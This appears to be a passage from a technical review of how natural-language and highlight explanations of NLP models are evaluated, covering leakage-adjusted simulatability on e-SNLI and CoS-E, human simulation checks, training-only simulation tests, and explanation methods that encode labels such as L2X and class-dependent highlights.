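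Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tested the control with deliberately bad explanations. They used a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the premise, and a model based on GPT-2 generated the explanations. This model normally received the photograph, the hypothesis and the label, but in the test it received only one of them. Explanations generated from the label alone could not draw on the photograph or the hypothesis, yet they scored 6.8 points on LAS, against 4.7 for those generated from all three. Sia and colleagues describe this difference as going in the "wrong" direction. Explanations generated from the hypothesis alone scored −3.5, and those from the photograph alone −6.3. The 2.1-point gap between the label-only explanations and those generated from all three inputs is small and has no confidence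 interval, so it is weak evidence that LAS tends to score label-only explanations higher. It is better evidence that LAS fails to penalize them, since a working control should have scored them well below explanations generated from all three inputs.

### Varying the number of leakage groups

Sorting explanations into two groups is a crude way to represent leakage, because an explanation that makes the right answer barely more likely than the others counts the same as one that makes it certain. Hase and colleagues used right and wrong predictions rather than T5's probabilities because, when T5 predicted from the explanation alone, its probabilities clustered just above one third, the level of chance, and were a poor guide to how often it was right.

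As a check, they corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve relating a model's scores to how often its predictions are right. They then divided the corrected scale into equal bins, computed the average effect d within each bin, and took the unweighted average across bins. As the number of bins grows, the score approaches the area under a curve that plots the effect of explanations against the probability of leakage. They tried between 2 and 100 bins. The estimates typically changed by less than one point, and the ranking of explanation methods almost always stayed the same.

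This result was not guaranteed, because the score can depend on the number of bins. Suppose explanations had no effect until the leakage probability passed 90%, and added 30 points above that level. With two bins, the score would be about 15 if nearly all the explanations in the upper bin were above 90%. With ten bins, nine would average zero and one would average 30, so the score would be 3. Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever possible, especially where the effect of explanations does not change linearly with the leakage probability.

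The check shows that their results did not depend much on where they set the boundary between leaking and non-leaking explanations. Every version of the score still relies on the same prediction from the explanation alone, so the check cannot establish that this proxy measures the right thing. An explanation that gives a good reason and one that only states the label can both make the output nearly certain, in which case they fall in the same bin however narrow the bins are.

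### When nearly every explanation leaks

The formula divides by n₀, so it gives no result if every explanation leaks. Pruthi and colleagues pointed this out, and Jiang and colleagues later could not compute LAS for a set of rationales that all stated the answer. A system that always writes "the answer is B", with the right label each time, gets no score if the simulator can infer the label from each explanation. An experimenter would notice this failure, so it is less dangerous than a misleading number.

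A misleading number can appear as soon as one explanation does not leak. Pruthi and colleagues write that if all but one explanation trivially leak the label, LAS will be high. The arithmetic is less definite. Take 999 leaking explanations with an average effect of +28 points. The remaining explanation makes up the whole non-leaking group, so LAS₀ is 100, 0 or −100:

| Effect of the one non-leaking explanation | LAS₀ | LAS |
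|---|---|---|
| Turns a wrong prediction into a right one | 100 | 64 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 14 |
| Turns a right prediction into a wrong one | −100 | −36 |

With the same 999 trivial explanations, the score can thus be very good or very bad, depending on the last explanation. A score of 64 requires the last explanation to correct a prediction that the simulator got wrong from the input alone and also from the explanation alone. If the last explanation is useless, the score is 14. If it names the wrong label and the simulator follows it, the score is −36 whenever the simulator would have been right without it. With a baseline accuracy of 70%, the average score for a misleading explanation of this kind is −21.

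Whether the middle value of 14 is high depends on the dataset. Chan and colleagues found that showing a simulator only the predicted label raised its accuracy by 18.6 points on CoS-E and 9.1 on e-SNLI. If one useless non-leaking explanation were added to a set of explanations that only state the label, the set's LAS would be 9.3 on CoS-E and about 4.6 on e-SNLI. The human explanations that Hase and colleagues tested scored 14.73 on CoS-E and 4.31 on e-SNLI. The two groups' simulators were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the e-SNLI result supports the worry of Pruthi and colleagues that almost purely trivial explanations could match human ones.

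Chan and colleagues start from the opposite requirement. They measure how consistent a rationale is with the predicted label, and they hold that a good measure should rank the bare label highest, since nothing agrees with the label better than the label itself. They concede that such a rationale provides very little information about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that future work should look beyond this kind of consistency.

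Real sets of explanations usually fall between these extremes. With 10 non-leaking explanations, one changed prediction among them still moves LAS by 5 points. With 300, roughly the number of non-leaking human explanations in the e-SNLI test set, one changed prediction moves it by less than 0.2 points. Hase and colleagues report confidence intervals with their scores and note that these widen when the non-leaking group is very small. These intervals reflect the uncertainty from having few items, but not the chance that k misclassifies some of them.

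## What the score showed for explanations of T5 models

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare human explanations with those of four systems, each based on the same version of T5 as the simulator. T5 models are far weaker than today's language models, so the results are better evidence of how the score behaves than of how well current models explain themselves. The datasets were e-SNLI and CoS-E, which takes its questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset. For e-SNLI, the main results come from models trained on a tenth of the data, because training some of the systems on all of it took about a week.

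### Four ways to generate an explanation

The four systems differ in whether the generator has an answer to explain. A reasoning generator (RE) writes its explanation from the input alone. A rationalizing generator (RA) receives the input and an answer, and explains that answer. The systems also differ in how they combine answering with explaining:

| System | Basis of the explanation | How the system answers |
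|---|---|---|
| ST-RE (serial, reasoning) | Input | A second T5 reads the input and the explanation |
| ST-RA (serial, rationalizing) | Input and a possible answer | A second T5 compares the possible answers, each with its own explanation |
| MT-RE (multi-task, reasoning) | Input | The same T5 answers without reading the explanation |
| MT-RA (multi-task, rationalizing) | Input and the model's answer | The same T5 answers without reading the explanation |

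For the question about marathon runners, ST-RA writes three explanations, one each for "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The second T5 scores each answer together with its explanation, and the system outputs the highest-scoring answer and its explanation. NILE has a similar structure. ST-RE follows the system that Rajani and colleagues built for CoS-E, and MT-RA follows the one that Camburu and colleagues built for e-SNLI.

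A multi-task system is a single T5 model trained both to answer and to explain. A word at the start of the input selects the task. The system's explanations cannot influence its answers. In MT-RE, the answer cannot influence the explanation either, so the two may be inconsistent.

None of the four systems differed significantly in accuracy from an ordinary T5, which answered 88.1% of e-SNLI items and 68.8% of CoS-E questions correctly. Learning to explain therefore did not noticeably harm the models' accuracy, but human explanations did not improve it either.

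### High simulation accuracy with a low score

The main results, with 95% confidence intervals for LAS, were as follows:

| Explanations | e-SNLI: simulation accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: simulation accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.36% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| MT-RE | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| MT-RA | 99.97% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
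| ST-RE | 93.87% | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| ST-RA | 99.84% | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

With MT-RA's explanations, the simulator mispredicted only about 3 of the 9,824 e-SNLI test items. Yet the LAS was a modest 4.34, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 8.5. The wide interval suggests that very few of the explanations were non-leaking. By the rough estimate from Chan and colleagues' figures, a set of bare labels with one useless non-leaking explanation would score about 4.6. The result is therefore no evidence that MT-RA's explanations contained anything beyond the label, although they may have.

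On CoS-E, the adjustment changes the ranking. MT-RA's explanations led to higher simulation accuracy than human explanations did, but MT-RA's LAS was slightly negative. About 86% of its explanations leaked the label. The remaining 137 or so determine half of the score, and they presumably misled the simulator often enough to cancel the gains from the leaking ones. On e-SNLI, MT-RE and ST-RE had almost the same simulation accuracy, but their LAS differed by 16 points.

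We can roughly estimate the gain in each leakage group for the human explanations on CoS-E. If the simulator's input-only baseline matched T5's own accuracy of 68.8%, the raw gain from the explanations was about 21 points. Since 85% of them leaked and the LAS was 14.73, the gain would be about 24 points in the leaking group and 5 in the non-leaking group. By this estimate, human explanations helped a little even when the simulator could not get the answer from the explanation alone.

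ST-RA had the highest LAS of the four systems on both datasets, and Hase and colleagues describe its scores as roughly human-level. They mean only that its explanations affected the simulator's accuracy about as much as human explanations did. The comparison is uneven because the simulator predicts human answers when given human explanations, but a T5 system's answers when given ST-RA's. The simulator is itself a T5 model, so it can probably predict another T5 model's answers from the question alone more often than it can predict human answers. That would leave ST-RA's explanations less room to improve its accuracy.

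BLEU scores missed these differences. On e-SNLI it gave MT-RE 19.54 and MT-RA 19.41, although their LAS scores were 20 points apart.

### Why explanations written without the answer did worse

Hase and colleagues attribute MT-RE's low scores to its non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. Suppose MT-RE outputs "neutral", but its explanation, written without access to that output, supports "contradiction". The simulator then wrongly predicts "contradiction", with or without the input, so the item counts as non-leaking. It lowers the score if the simulator would have predicted correctly from the input alone.

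The e-SNLI score of −15.83 means that the effects in the two groups add up to about −32 points. Unless the leaking explanations also lowered the simulator's accuracy, the non-leaking ones must have lowered it by about 32 points or more. This is a fault in the explanations, because an explanation that argues for a different answer from the one the model gave cannot be a faithful account of the model's decision.

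ST-RE had a milder problem. Its explanations tended to leak on items where the simulator could already predict the output from the input. An explanation cannot improve a prediction that is already right, so the simulator's accuracy rose little in the leaking group.

Rationalizing generators write each explanation for a specific answer, which helps them avoid MT-RE's mistake but also makes it easier to give the answer away. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* illustrates both effects with separately trained T5 models. One wrote a label followed by a rationale, and another wrote a rationale from the input alone. A further model then tried to pick the correct CoS-E answer from the rationale and the options, without the question. It was right 62.0% of the time with the first kind of rationale and 53.5% with the second. On e-SNLI, the figures were 90.5% and 89.1%. Rationales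 written after a label pointed more reliably to the correct answer, but a leakage indicator would count this as leakage. LAS gives full credit for leaks that improve predictions, so it cannot show how much of the rationalizing generators' advantage came from better reasons rather than clearer hints.

Both kinds of rationale reduced the accuracy of a model that also saw the question and had to choose the correct answer. On CoS-E, the loss was 6.2 points for rationales written after a label and 12.1 for those written from the question alone. Some of this loss comes from rationales that support a wrong answer, since the target was the gold label. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports a similar loss of 13.1 points for generated CoS-E rationales and suggests that LAS might be a better measure. But generated explanations can also appear harmful under LAS, as MT-RE's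 negative score on CoS-E shows.

### Comparing T5 with human simulators

All these scores use T5 as a stand-in for a human reader. To check this choice, three of the paper's authors acted as simulators on 600 items, with human and ST-RA explanations from both datasets. For each item, one saw only the input, another only the explanation, and the third both, which made 1,800 responses. They received no training on earlier examples.

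The leakage indicators from T5 and from people compare as follows:

| | People: leaking | People: non-leaking |
|---|---|---|
| T5: leaking | 341 | 45 |
| T5: non-leaking | 87 | 127 |

T5 and people agreed on whether an explanation leaked the output in 78% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Most disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. Of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking, people could recover the output from 87, or 41%. These errors matter because the non-leaking group makes up half of the score even when it is small. We would also expect them on CoS-E, where the simulator was not trained to predict from explanations alone.

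However, some of the 87 may be lucky guesses by people. Someone guessing at random among three options is right half as often as wrong, so if all 127 wrong answers were guesses, we would expect about 63 lucky ones. The 41% also may not hold for the full datasets, because the authors balanced the sample across T5's different results.

The effects of single explanations on T5 and on people matched less well, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped people and 104 made no difference to them. One CoS-E question asks where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. ST-RA's explanation was "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." T5 predicted "garage" only with the explanation, but the person who saw only the question also predicted it.

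Explanations misled T5 on 85 items but misled people on only 23 of those. Only 11 explanations helped T5 and misled people, or the reverse. Scores based on human simulators would therefore tend to be closer to zero than scores based on T5.

Part of the mismatch may come from the design of the check. Different people made the predictions with and without the explanation, so a difference between two people can look like an effect of the explanation. The task was also hard, and the authors chose the correct label for only about 70% of the e-SNLI items and 72% of the CoS-E questions, though the sample was not typical.

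People were also better at predicting human answers, while T5 was better at predicting a model's. The difference in accuracy averaged 12.8 points. Explanations that get a high LAS with a T5 simulator may therefore not be equally helpful to a person.

The check supports the leakage indicator fairly well but supports the scores of individual items only weakly. An average over thousands of items could still be accurate if the errors cancel out. But the check included only one generator, so it cannot show whether people would rank the four generators in the same order as T5 did.

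### Why crowdworkers' ratings did not follow LAS

Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations from 1 to 5. They drew 200 items from each dataset and showed the human explanation and the four generated ones in random order, each with the answer it was supposed to support. They excluded workers who gave high ratings to explanations that contradicted the answer, which left 902 responses.

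The ratings did not rise with LAS. Among leaking explanations on e-SNLI, those that helped the simulator had an average rating of 3.18, compared with 3.25 for those that made no difference and 2.96 for those that misled it. Explanations that made no difference also had the highest average rating among non-leaking explanations on e-SNLI and in both groups on CoS-E, although many of these gaps are within the margin of error.

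Leakage predicted ratings best in a regression on the simulator's results. Ratings were about 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 higher on e-SNLI when the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone (p < .001 for both). The increases were smaller when it predicted the output correctly from the input and explanation together, at 0.14 (p = .07) and 0.20 (p = .03).

In the raw averages, unlike in the regression, ratings differ more with the simulator's correctness than with leakage. On CoS-E, explanations had an average rating of 2.60 when the simulator was right with both the input and explanation, and 2.34 when it was wrong. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 and non-leaking ones 2.44. e-SNLI has the same pattern. Correctness and leakage overlap heavily, and leakage has the stronger association with ratings only once the regression separates their contributions. The evidence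 that ratings depend mainly on leakage is therefore less clear than the p-values suggest.

The instructions asked workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Leaking explanations may still have received high ratings because, as Hase and colleagues point out, good explanations usually leak. They suggest that collecting ratings unaffected by leakage may require a highly controlled setting.

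The ratings probably matched LAS poorly partly because the workers already knew the answer. They could judge whether an explanation supported it, but not easily whether the explanation would have helped someone who did not know it. Hase and Bansal's study had also found no evidence that students' ratings predicted their success in simulation. Subjective ratings are thus a poor substitute for a simulation test. The weak relationship is also partly due to the item scores, which are noisy and can only be −1, 0 or 1.

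In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured whether explanations helped people answer questions, rather than how people rated them. People answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. A rationale counted as useful if, by the majority vote of five people, it turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Only 17.8% of rationales counted as useful on one dataset and 15.3% on another, although a rationale could not count as useful if people were already right.

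A rationale could be useful even when it was false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's rationale placed the start of that movement in the late 1600s, yet it led people to the correct answer, "yes". Joshi and colleagues also found that how closely a rationale was associated with the model's answer was not important for its usefulness, since that answer could be wrong. Their test measures how much a rationale helps people do the task, whereas a simulation test measures how much it helps them predict the model's output, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

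### Training a system not to leak

Hase and colleagues also tried to train the two multi-task systems to write explanations that help a simulator without giving away the answer. They trained the task model and a small T5 simulator together. For input x, explanation e and output ŷ, they added the following loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −[α · log p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · log p(ŷ | e)].

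Here p is the probability that the simulator assigns to the task model's output. The loss falls when the simulator predicts the output well from the input and explanation together, and rises when it predicts well from the explanation alone. The main version of the method used a weight α of 0.8 for CoS-E and 0.9 for e-SNLI.

A trivial explanation makes both probabilities close to 1, so its loss is about 0. An explanation that leaves the simulator at chance by itself (p = ⅓) but raises p to 0.9 when combined with the input has a loss of about −0.14 at α = 0.8 (lower is better). It would tie with the trivial explanation if p with the input were about 0.76, or about 0.89 for e-SNLI, where the penalty is weaker.

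Under this formula, the loss falls further when the explanation by itself points to a wrong answer. A system could therefore lower its loss by writing explanations that mislead any reader who lacks the input, as long as the simulator can decode them with the input. Hase and colleagues do not report that this happened.

A system writes an explanation by choosing one word after another, and these discrete choices block the usual way of calculating how to adjust the model. The researchers tried two workarounds. One approximates the missing gradients (SGD), and the other uses reinforcement learning (RL), which proved unstable. The resulting LAS scores were:

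| System and dataset | Ordinary training | SGD | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, e-SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| MT-RA, e-SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| MT-RE, CoS-E | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| MT-RA, CoS-E | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

SGD reduced the share of leaking explanations for MT-RA on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21%, a drop of about 100 of the 950 explanations. Simulation accuracy also fell, from 92.31% to 87.68%, while LAS rose by 4.4 points. However, of the four changes in LAS under SGD, only the improvement for MT-RE on e-SNLI was statistically significant. The penalty can evidently reduce leakage, but there is little evidence that it produces better explanations.

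Peter Hase, the paper's first author, later returned to training for simulatability with much larger models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's written reasoning when it lets a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. They compare this simulator with one that sees the model's original answer but not its reasoning. Merely repeating the answer gives no advantage in that comparison, so the method needs no separate penalty for leakage. On questions from SNLI, training raised the benefit of seeing the reasoning from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. (*Self-CTRL* also rewards explanations that predict a model's behavior on related inputs.)

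### Effects of the random seed and the simulator

Neural networks start training from random settings, which a number called the seed determines. Hase and colleagues repeated their main experiments with two more seeds, retraining all the models each time:

| Explanations | e-SNLI: LAS for seeds 1, 2, 3 | CoS-E: LAS for seeds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31, 1.68, 5.34 | 14.73, 15.46, 16.16 |
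| MT-RE | −15.83, −5.55, −4.66 | −7.07, −5.38, −3.53 |
| MT-RA | 4.34, 2.12, 2.21 | −1.31, 0.32, 6.33 |
| ST-RE | 0.55, 1.19, 1.35 | 3.76, 1.82, 2.46 |
| ST-RA | 6.74, 4.93, 5.14 | 10.32, 7.24, 13.43 |

MT-RE's score of −15.83 on e-SNLI is an outlier. The other two seeds gave scores about ten points higher. The confidence interval was only ±1.81, but it does not cover variation between training runs.

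Training against leakage had one significant result, an improvement that could be entirely due to luck. The improved score was −10.08, but MT-RE scored higher than that under ordinary training with either of the other seeds. The researchers ran the new training with only one seed because it required so much computing.

The advantage of rationalizing generators is much better supported. On both datasets and with every seed, each rationalizing system scored higher than the reasoning system with the same training scheme. ST-RA also outscored the other three generators every time. Compared with human explanations, it scored lower on CoS-E with all three seeds but higher on e-SNLI with two of the three.

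The human explanations and answers are the same in every run, so any change in their score must come from the simulator. On e-SNLI, that score ranged from 1.68 to 5.34 across retrained T5 simulators. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large lowered it from 4.31 to −1.09 ± 2.69, so human explanations appear helpful with T5 as the simulator but have no clear effect with RoBERTa-Large. The same replacement lowered ST-RA from 6.74 to 4.74 ± 9.68 and ST-RE from 0.55 to −0.44 ± 0.95, but these changes are harder to interpret because the task model changed too.

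The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the two models' pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of general text. Pretraining can greatly change how much a simulator gains from a label. On e-SNLI, adding just the predicted label raised the score by 9.1 points for the pretrained simulator that Chan and colleagues used but by 54.8 points for one without pretraining, presumably because the second could predict much less from the input alone. The choice of simulator still affects scores with recent language models. Poché and colleagues found that explanations brought small gains with three simulators but not with a fourth.

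## Explanations shown only in training, and highlighted words that encode the label

Hase and colleagues scored explanations written as sentences, but many explanation methods only highlight words in the input. Suppose a method highlights the first tenth of a movie review whenever the task model outputs "positive", and the next tenth whenever it outputs "negative". The highlighted words might be "I saw this with my brother", which has no bearing on the output. Anyone who knows this rule can still infer the output from the highlight's position.

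Pruthi and colleagues call such highlights "Trojan explanations". One earlier discussion of the problem they cite is *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, which considers systems where one part hides most of the input and another part decides from what is left. The remaining words cause the decision, so highlighting them is accurate in a narrow sense. But people also attribute intent to the system, so a reader who sees "I saw this with my brother" highlighted will look for a reason that those words don't contain.

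### Why a code wins a communication game

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat explanation as communication. An explainer sees the input and the task model's output ŷ, and sends a message m made of words from the input. A layperson, either a human or a simple model, reads the message and guesses the output. The communication success rate is the share of guesses that match ŷ.

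In text classification the layperson doesn't see the input, so the success rate equals the share of explanations that LAS would count as leaking. The goal is therefore to maximize the leakage that Hase and colleagues tried to control for, and an explainer and a layperson who agree on a code score 100%.

Pruthi and colleagues write that their position code would get a perfect score in this game, but this is true only if the layperson can see where the highlighted words appeared in the text. In the experiments of Treviso and Martins, the layperson received the words in no particular order, so a position code would not work, but a code based on which words are chosen still would. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of an explainer that sends a period for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

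Treviso and Martins foresaw the danger, which is greatest when the explainer and the layperson train together. They barred the explainer from sending common function words, and they hid the task model's output from it most of the time. They also rewarded it for matching the task model's internal state. To check for codes, they measured the variety of the words sent, using entropy, which is low when the explainer keeps sending the same few words. These are the results on IMDb, a collection of movie reviews:

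| How often the explainer saw the output by the end of training | Success rate | Entropy of the words sent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.04% | 6.16 |
| 20% of the time | 98.52% | 6.05 |
| 50% of the time | 99.68% | 5.63 |
| Always | 99.92% | 3.72 |

For comparison, a standard method that sends the words with the highest attention (the weights with which a network combines the words of its input) had a success rate of 94.44% and an entropy of 9.38. If the entropies are in bits, 9.38 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 670 words, and 3.72 to choosing evenly among about 13. Communication was nearly perfect when the vocabulary was smallest. Even the explainer that never saw the output used a much smaller vocabulary than the standard method, presumably because it could infer the likely output from the review.

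Treviso and Martins settled on showing the output 20% of the time, then replaced the layperson model with humans. On IMDb, people recovered 96.75% of the outputs from messages of about three words. On SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, they recovered only 58.0%, while the model trained alongside the explainer recovered 93.5%. The two models evidently relied on associations that people do not share. Entropy did not reveal this problem, since the SNLI messages were as varied as those of the standard methods. The high human score on IMDb does not prove that the explanations were good either. Anyone could infer a "negative" output from "dull", "awful" and "waste" without learning what the task model does with a mixed review.

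### Removing the explanation before the test

Pruthi and colleagues show the simulator explanations only during training, as Hase and Bansal had done with people, so it can't read the label from an explanation during the test. They call the task model the teacher and the simulator, which is usually also a model, the student.

They compare the task model to a graduate admissions committee. A future applicant studies past applications and the decisions on them to work out what the committee wants. If the committee explains each decision, the applicant should get better at predicting decisions on new applications. An explanation such as "We received far too many applications" would not help, and neither would one that only encodes the decision, which the applicant already has.

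Formally, one simulator f₀ trains on pairs of an input and the task model's output, (x, ŷ). A second simulator f₁ trains on the same pairs with explanations added, (x, e, ŷ). Both then predict outputs for new inputs without any explanation. If A(f) is the simulation accuracy of f on these new inputs, the value of the explanations is

gain = A(f₁) − A(f₀).

The framework leaves open how a simulator should learn from a highlight, and Pruthi and colleagues try two ways. In *attention regularization*, the simulator pays a penalty during training when its attention differs from the highlight:

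loss = −log p(ŷ | x) + λ · KL(highlight ‖ attention).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The highlight counts as a distribution spread evenly over the highlighted words, with almost nothing elsewhere. In *multitask learning*, the simulator has to predict both the output and which words the explanation highlights:

loss = −log p(ŷ | x) − log p(e | x).

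The same network does both jobs, so what it learns about the highlights can improve its predictions.

To check that the gain depends on the quality of the explanations, Pruthi and colleagues used movie reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported their verdict. With 600 training reviews, attention regularization raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. As the researchers randomly removed more of the marks, accuracy fell (its correlation with the amount of noise was −0.72).

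### What the planted code scored

The task model in the main experiment was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDb reviews. Seven explanation methods each highlighted 10% of the words in a review. The methods disagreed widely. For example, LIME and attention shared only 15% of their highlighted words, while two random selections would share 10%. Pruthi and colleagues added random highlights and the position code from the start of this section, and trained four kinds of simulator. Some of the simulation accuracies follow, in percent. A BiLSTM is an older and weaker network than BERT.

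| Simulator, training method, number of examples | No explanation | Random words | Position code | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, attention regularization, 1,000 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 93.9 |
| BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| BERT-large, attention regularization, 1,000 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| BERT-large, multitask, 8,000 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
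| BiLSTM with attention, attention regularization, 1,000 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 | 71.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| BiLSTM, multitask, 8,000 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 88.3 |

With attention regularization, the code lowered the BERT-base simulator's score by 8.7 points, probably because the penalty pushed the simulator's attention toward the opening of every review, regardless of where the reviewer expressed an opinion. With multitask learning, we expect the code to make little difference, because predicting whether the highlight covers the first or second tenth of the review is the same task as predicting the output.

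Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not outperform the control. The position code did raise the BiLSTM's accuracy by 6.3 points with 4,000 examples, but random highlights, which carry no information about the task model, raised it by 4.7. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the content of the highlights. Training on a second task may stabilize a weak network, or the control may have scored low by chance. With 8,000 examples, the code beat the control by only 0.6 points and scored below random highlights. Pruthi and colleagues do not mark the 6.3-point gain as statistically significant, although they do mark the smaller gain from DeepLIFT, another method, in the same column.

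The exception matters more for the genuine methods. LIME brought this BiLSTM to 77.1%, which Pruthi and colleagues count as a significant gain over no explanation, but the position code did slightly better. Attention's gain was 7.0 points over no explanation but only 2.3 over random highlights. So a simulator trained without explanations is too weak a control by itself, at least for multitask learning. Attention still beat both random highlights and the position code in every setting, including with the BiLSTM that has no attention of its own.

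Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test with people. Thirty crowdworkers each read 60 movie reviews, 40 of them with highlights, and guessed the task model's output for the 20 without. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the task model was wrong on half of the reviews. Accuracy was 68% for workers who had seen LIME's highlights, 69% for attention and 75% for random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (smallest p = .14). With ten workers per group, the study could have detected only a large effect, so it neither supports nor refutes the ranking from the automated test. The claim that attention explains best rests on simulators that are themselves neural networks.

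### What the training-only test leaves open

An explanation could defeat the test by listing all the task model's weights, which would let the simulator copy the model and predict its outputs perfectly. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allow only kinds of explanation that people can understand, and they use simulators whose structure differs from the task model's, so copying the weights would not work. They add that for a model with only a few weights, listing them would be a reasonable explanation.

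A subtler code might get past both restrictions. The planted explanation carried only the label, which the simulator already had. A highlight that moved further into the review as the task model's confidence rose would convey that confidence, which the labels don't include. A simulator might then learn to predict the model's output on borderline reviews better without learning the reasons for it. Pruthi and colleagues did not test such a code.

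The gain also depends on how many examples the simulator is trained on. In a question-answering experiment, explanations improved the simulator's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 with 4,000. With 16,000, the same kind of explanations gave no benefit. A gain of zero may therefore mean only that the simulator had enough examples to do without explanations.

The choice of simulator and training method also affects the ranking of explanation methods. Rankings from different combinations had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means an identical order. When only the settings of one kind of simulator changed, the correlation was much higher, at 0.95. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over varied simulators, training methods and numbers of examples.

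All of these experiments used highlights or, for question answering, annotations that link a phrase in the question to a phrase in the passage. Attention regularization can't be applied directly to a free-text rationale, because the rationale's words may not appear in the input. Researchers could adapt multitask learning by training the simulator to write the rationale. But Pruthi and colleagues point out that a fair comparison between formats would need explanations with similar amounts of information, and a sentence can carry far more than a highlight.

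### Codes that nobody designed

The position code was planted deliberately, but explanation methods can learn similar codes without being designed to. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found one in L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. L2X classified 96.0% of handwritten digit images correctly from a single pixel per image.

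A digit cannot be identified from the brightness of a single pixel. The selector had learned to recognize the digit from the whole image and pick a different location for each digit, and the predictor had learned which digit each location stood for. Training rewards this behavior. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal solution for such a pair of networks highlights at most one feature.

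*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a similar case in text. In reviews of how beers look, a jointly trained selector tended to highlight color words, which appear at the start of most of the reviews. The paper explains how this can become a code in which some colors stand for "positive" and others for "negative". The system was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews.

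To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator that trains on inputs with random parts hidden. Because the hiding is random, the evaluator cannot learn that a particular location stands for a particular digit. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, about the rate of guessing among ten digits. REAL-X, their own method, also trains its predictor on randomly hidden inputs, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. An evaluator that trains on the explanations themselves lacks this protection because it can learn the code. The same is true of a simulator that trains on explanations and then sees them during the test, as T5 does in LAS.

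Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that avoiding position codes is not enough. For each movie review, they took the label the task model predicted and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. They used no other information about the task model. From those ten words, EVAL-X still recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time, compared with the task model's accuracy of 92.5%. The drop was less than 10%, which by the researchers' standard meant that EVAL-X had not detected the encoding. With 100 words, the drop was negligible.

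The result depends partly on the fact that EVAL-X measures whether highlighted words are evidence for the label, while in a simulation test they must be informative about the task model. If "superb" and "masterpiece" appear in a review, they are real evidence that it is positive, and EVAL-X correctly scores them as such, but they may have played no part in the task model's decision.

### Highlights that argue for one class

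Many widely used methods leak the label because they explain one label at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its highlights change with the label being explained. LIME is class-dependent, and so is SHAP, which scores each feature by its average effect on the chosen label over many combinations of the other features. Such methods rank the features that support the chosen label highest and those that oppose it lowest, so a reader who sees only the top of the ranking sees only the evidence for that label.

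In one example, a hospital note says the patient "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient might have a 55% chance of readmission. If the highlight for "readmission" omits "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

Jethani and colleagues prove three results about this effect:

- If a method knows the true label, its highlights can predict that label better than the full input does. The extra accuracy can only come from the label itself.
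- If a method does not know the true label, this cannot happen on average.
- If a method explains the predicted label, its highlights can still make that label look more likely than it is for some inputs.

The last result is the relevant one for simulation tests, where the explainer normally explains the task model's own output. A simulator that reads only "chest pain" will predict "readmission" more readily than one that reads the whole note. Its prediction will often match the task model's output, but those two words don't show that the task model was nearly undecided.

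Their remedy is to use distribution-aware methods, which try to preserve the probabilities of all the labels at once. SHAP-KL is SHAP with a different measure of what a set of features is worth. For an input x and a subset of its features xₛ, the value is

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | xₛ)).

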